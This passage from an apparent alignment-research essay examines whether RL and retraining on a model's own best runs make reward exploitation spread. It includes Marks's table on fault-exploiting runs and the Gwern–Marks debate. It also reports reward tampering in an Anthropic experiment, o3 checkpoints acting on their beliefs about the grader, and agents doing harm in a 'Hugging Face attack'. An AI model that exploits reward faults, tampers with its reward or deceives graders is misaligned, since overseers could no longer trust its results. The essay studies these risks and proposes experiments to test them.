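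The story depends on a model tuned to give good answers. A pure predictor would suggest what a typical writer would suggest, which is probably a shop. The argument therefore applies more to models trained with RL, or whose outputs are heavily selected at run time, than to next-token prediction itself. Auto-GPT gave real models a similar loop in 2023 and mostly failed at simple tasks. Veedrac would have expected this, because the argument attributes the danger to the quality of the answers, not to the loop.

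### Retraining on the best runs

Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, took a position between these views in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022). The paper begins by comparing two ways to make a picture of a cat. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier is as certain as possible that it shows a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model, which produces new examples like its training data, produces an ordinary picture of a cat. Marks wanted agents that resemble the generative model, with behavior that scores well and still looks normal.

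A Decision Transformer trained on human records comes close. If nobody in the records breaks a vase, the model is unlikely to break one, even if the reward ignores vases. But it can't do much better than the best people it learned from. Marks therefore considered online generative modeling, the approach used in Online Decision Transformer, in which the model acts, adds its own runs to the data, retrains, and again tries for a high reward.

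The model drifts away from human behavior because retraining favors some of its runs over others. If it retrained on all its own runs equally, the updates would cancel out on average. The speed of the drift depends on how the program sets the target return. Marks preferred to request a return in the top few percent of past runs and raise the target as the runs improve.

Suppose, as Marks did in the comments, that the data hold 10,000 runs and the program prompts the model for a return in the top 5%. By chance, one run has exploited a fault in the reward and outscored all the others. That run is one of the top 500, so a model that matches the data exactly will repeat the exploit 0.2% of the time. If 10,000 new runs then replace the old ones, 20 of them will exploit the fault, making up 4% of the new top 500. The table continues the calculation, and its last column shows the results with a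 safeguard Marks suggested, in which half the data always come from people.

| Times retrained | Runs that exploit the fault | With half the data always human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Marks hoped that bad behavior would appear slowly enough for people to notice and penalize it. In this example they would have little time. Someone who checks 100 runs has an 18% chance of seeing the model exploit the fault after the first retraining and a 98% chance after the second. After the third, the model usually exploits it. The human data slow this change but don't prevent it, because the program still requests scores that the model can reach only by exploiting the fault.

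Other targets give different results. If the program keeps requesting the same ordinary return, nothing pushes the model to copy a run that earned far more. If the program instead weights runs in proportion to $e^{\text{reward}}$, the model's behavior can change immediately. Suppose the run that exploited the fault scores 10 points more than the other 9,999, which all score the same. It then gets about 22,000 times the weight of any other run, and after one retraining the model exploits the fault 69% of the time. Marks was most nervous about this version, which has the same best policy as RL with a KL penalty.

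Gwern objected that even the cautious version could change all at once. A clone that strays too close to a vase faces an unfamiliar situation and may do anything. A model that understands its environment can also change its plans after one experience. It might even change them after only being told about the fault, as a person who hears that the cheese has been moved goes straight to the new place. If scores have always been near 100 and one run earns 10,000, the model should conclude that it had misjudged what a high score is.

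Marks replied that Gwern had misdescribed the algorithm. The model learns to act as past runs with the requested return did, rather than searching for ways to get that return. If 499 of the 500 top runs did not exploit the fault, a model that switched to exploiting it would predict those runs badly. The program also computes the target return from the stored runs, so the model's own estimate of what counts as high doesn't matter.

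Marks is right about the algorithm as described, and the formula from Brandfonbrener and colleagues supports the point about proportions. Gwern's objection about the outlier applies more strongly to the model of Lee and colleagues, which forecasts returns and draws its own target from the high ones. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues also support the point about words, since made-up documents about a grader were enough to change how a model behaved. A large language model in Marks's loop might therefore change faster than the table suggests.

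Marks proposed experiments that could show how fast an agent's behavior changes when it retrains on its own runs. In one, an agent in a simple grid world has to water tomatoes, but it can also put a bucket on its head so that every tomato looks watered. After training the agent on human runs that ignore the bucket, researchers would let it retrain on its own runs and see whether it takes up the trick gradually or all at once.

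### Does pretraining still restrain the model?

Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits, such as ambition or resentment, because the model draws on characters in human writing. Those who think reward optimization is only hidden expect the influence of these characters to weaken as RL training increases.

For short problems, the evidence suggests caution about claiming that RL greatly changes a model. Yue and colleagues found that base models, given enough attempts, could already solve most of what their RL-trained versions solved. The experiments by Jose and Stastny, in which one sentence permitting cheating kept the learned cheating from spreading, also fit the persona account. But neither study covers the amount of RL that the largest developers now use, and the calculation above shows how quickly repeated selection can make a rare behavior common.

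Developers could sample their base models many thousands of times and compare the outputs with the trained models' worst behavior. Finding the same kinds of misbehavior in both should persuade skeptics that pretraining still matters. If a heavily trained model used harmful strategies that its base model never produced and relied on internal features that its base model lacked, Marks and colleagues would have to give up much of their theory.

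### Does reward become a goal?

The evidence is mixed. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, as Turner would have predicted. But the behavior of late o3 checkpoints followed their beliefs about the grader, which is evidence for the reward-maximizer picture.

That second result nearly fits Turner's definition, because a model that believed the grader rewarded honesty usually gave up the task rather than break its promise. But a well-behaved character would also choose honesty, and the model did not try to interfere with the reward itself.

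Turner says the prediction would clearly fail if, after ordinary RL, a system chose higher reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with it or deceiving the grader. Gwern's side should lose confidence if a model's beliefs about the grader stopped affecting its behavior once the user's wishes were clear, even after much more RL. If changing a model's internal estimate of its expected grade changed its choices across unrelated tasks, that would be strong evidence for Gwern.

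### Does danger require a lasting goal?

The older arguments about resources and shutdown assume an agent that keeps the same goal for a long time, whereas Veedrac's argument assumes only a strong search for good answers to a question someone has asked.

The Hugging Face attack is the most relevant case so far. The agents did harm while working on tasks from their prompts, and the investigation found nothing that could only be explained by a goal lasting beyond the test. This supports Veedrac's view, though it doesn't rule out that RL had built a lasting interest in scores into the weights.

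Running the same model on unrelated tasks could help decide between the two explanations. If it looked for a scorer even in ordinary work where nobody had mentioned one, a lasting goal would be the better explanation. If the behavior disappeared when the task was solvable or the prompt changed, a temporary goal and strong selection would be enough to explain the attack. Veedrac's view would lose support if models without lasting goals kept giving harmless answers as developers selected those answers increasingly strongly for results.
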